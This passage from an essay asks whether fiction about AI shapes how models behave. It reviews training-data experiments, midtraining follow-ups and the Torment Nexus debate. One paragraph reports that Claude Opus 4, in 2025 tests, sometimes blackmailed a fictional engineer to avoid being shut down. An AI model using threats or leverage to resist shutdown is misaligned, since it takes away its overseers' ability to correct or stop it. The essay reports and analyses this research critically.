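Ordinary discussion of AI seems to have made the models choose worse, since the model trained on very little of it did better on both sets of questions. The extra documents about bad AI had much less effect, adding six points to the rate of bad choices on the article questions and nothing on the others. With two options, a model that answered at random would choose the bad one half the time, so 51% may reflect confusion as easily as a preference for bad options. The documents about good AI had by far the largest effect.

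All four models then went through the same further training, of the kind that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant. The model trained on text about good AI still chose badly less often when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, at 9% of the time compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra documents about bad AI also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But when they added the documents about bad AI only near the end of the original training, some of the harm lasted through the further training.

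These results provide little evidence about novels in particular. The invented documents included science-fiction passages and film plots, but also research papers, news and lectures, and the filter removed factual writing about AI along with the fiction. When the team tried stories about good AI alone, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, they worked poorly. Tice and colleagues also note that they trained each model only once, used no reinforcement learning, and tested the models by having them choose answers to short questions, which is very different from acting over hours with real tools.

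In tests in 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat, so in an unfamiliar situation with tools it fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on. The model also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers thought that it treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story, and that it had "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction.

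Headlines left out this qualification and presented the explanation as a finding, as in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) and Leistner's Euronews report, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (2026). Kutasov and colleagues never trained a Claude without science fiction to see whether it would still blackmail anyone. They did show that training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Fiction may have helped more here than in Tice and colleagues' study because these stories explained the characters' reasons and inner lives, and because the model was more capable.

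Later work suggests that such effects are fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI ran a follow-up to the study by Tice and colleagues, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports that the follow-up found the effects tended to disappear once a model had been trained to reason, and found no clear gain in more realistic tests.

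In a simpler experiment of their own, Baines and colleagues trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning crews to trading ships. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they repeated the training with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour the cheaper crew, the model followed the charter in only 13% of such cases, although it endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before.

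None of that text was about hostile machines, so it is only indirect evidence here. But if a few examples can undo the effect of so much training text, novels about hostile machines are unlikely to set a model's character permanently. Relying on novels about kinder machines would be equally unwise. The behavior developers reward in later training probably matters more than either kind of novel, and it is also the part of training they control most directly.

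### Did the warnings inspire the builders?

Fiction may have had more influence on the people who build AI. In 2021 the comedy writer Alex Blechman joked about a technology company announcing that it had created the Torment Nexus, from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*. The phrase caught on as a complaint that readers treat cautionary tales as plans. Charles Stross made the same complaint at length in *Scientific American* in 2023, asking technology billionaires to stop trying to make the science fiction of their youth real. His novel *Accelerando* (2005) also features incomprehensible minds descended from human technology.

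The complaint that the novel makes readers eager for the Singularity has some merit, given how much Yudkowsky and Clemmensen looked forward to it in the 1990s. But the passage that moved Yudkowsky wasn't about the Blight, and Vinge also led him to his later position as the best-known advocate of stopping AI development. To hold the complaint against the novel, we would need to know how many readers it made eager and how many it made careful, and nobody has counted either group. Vinge himself expected rivalry between companies and governments to get the machines built regardless of what anyone had read.
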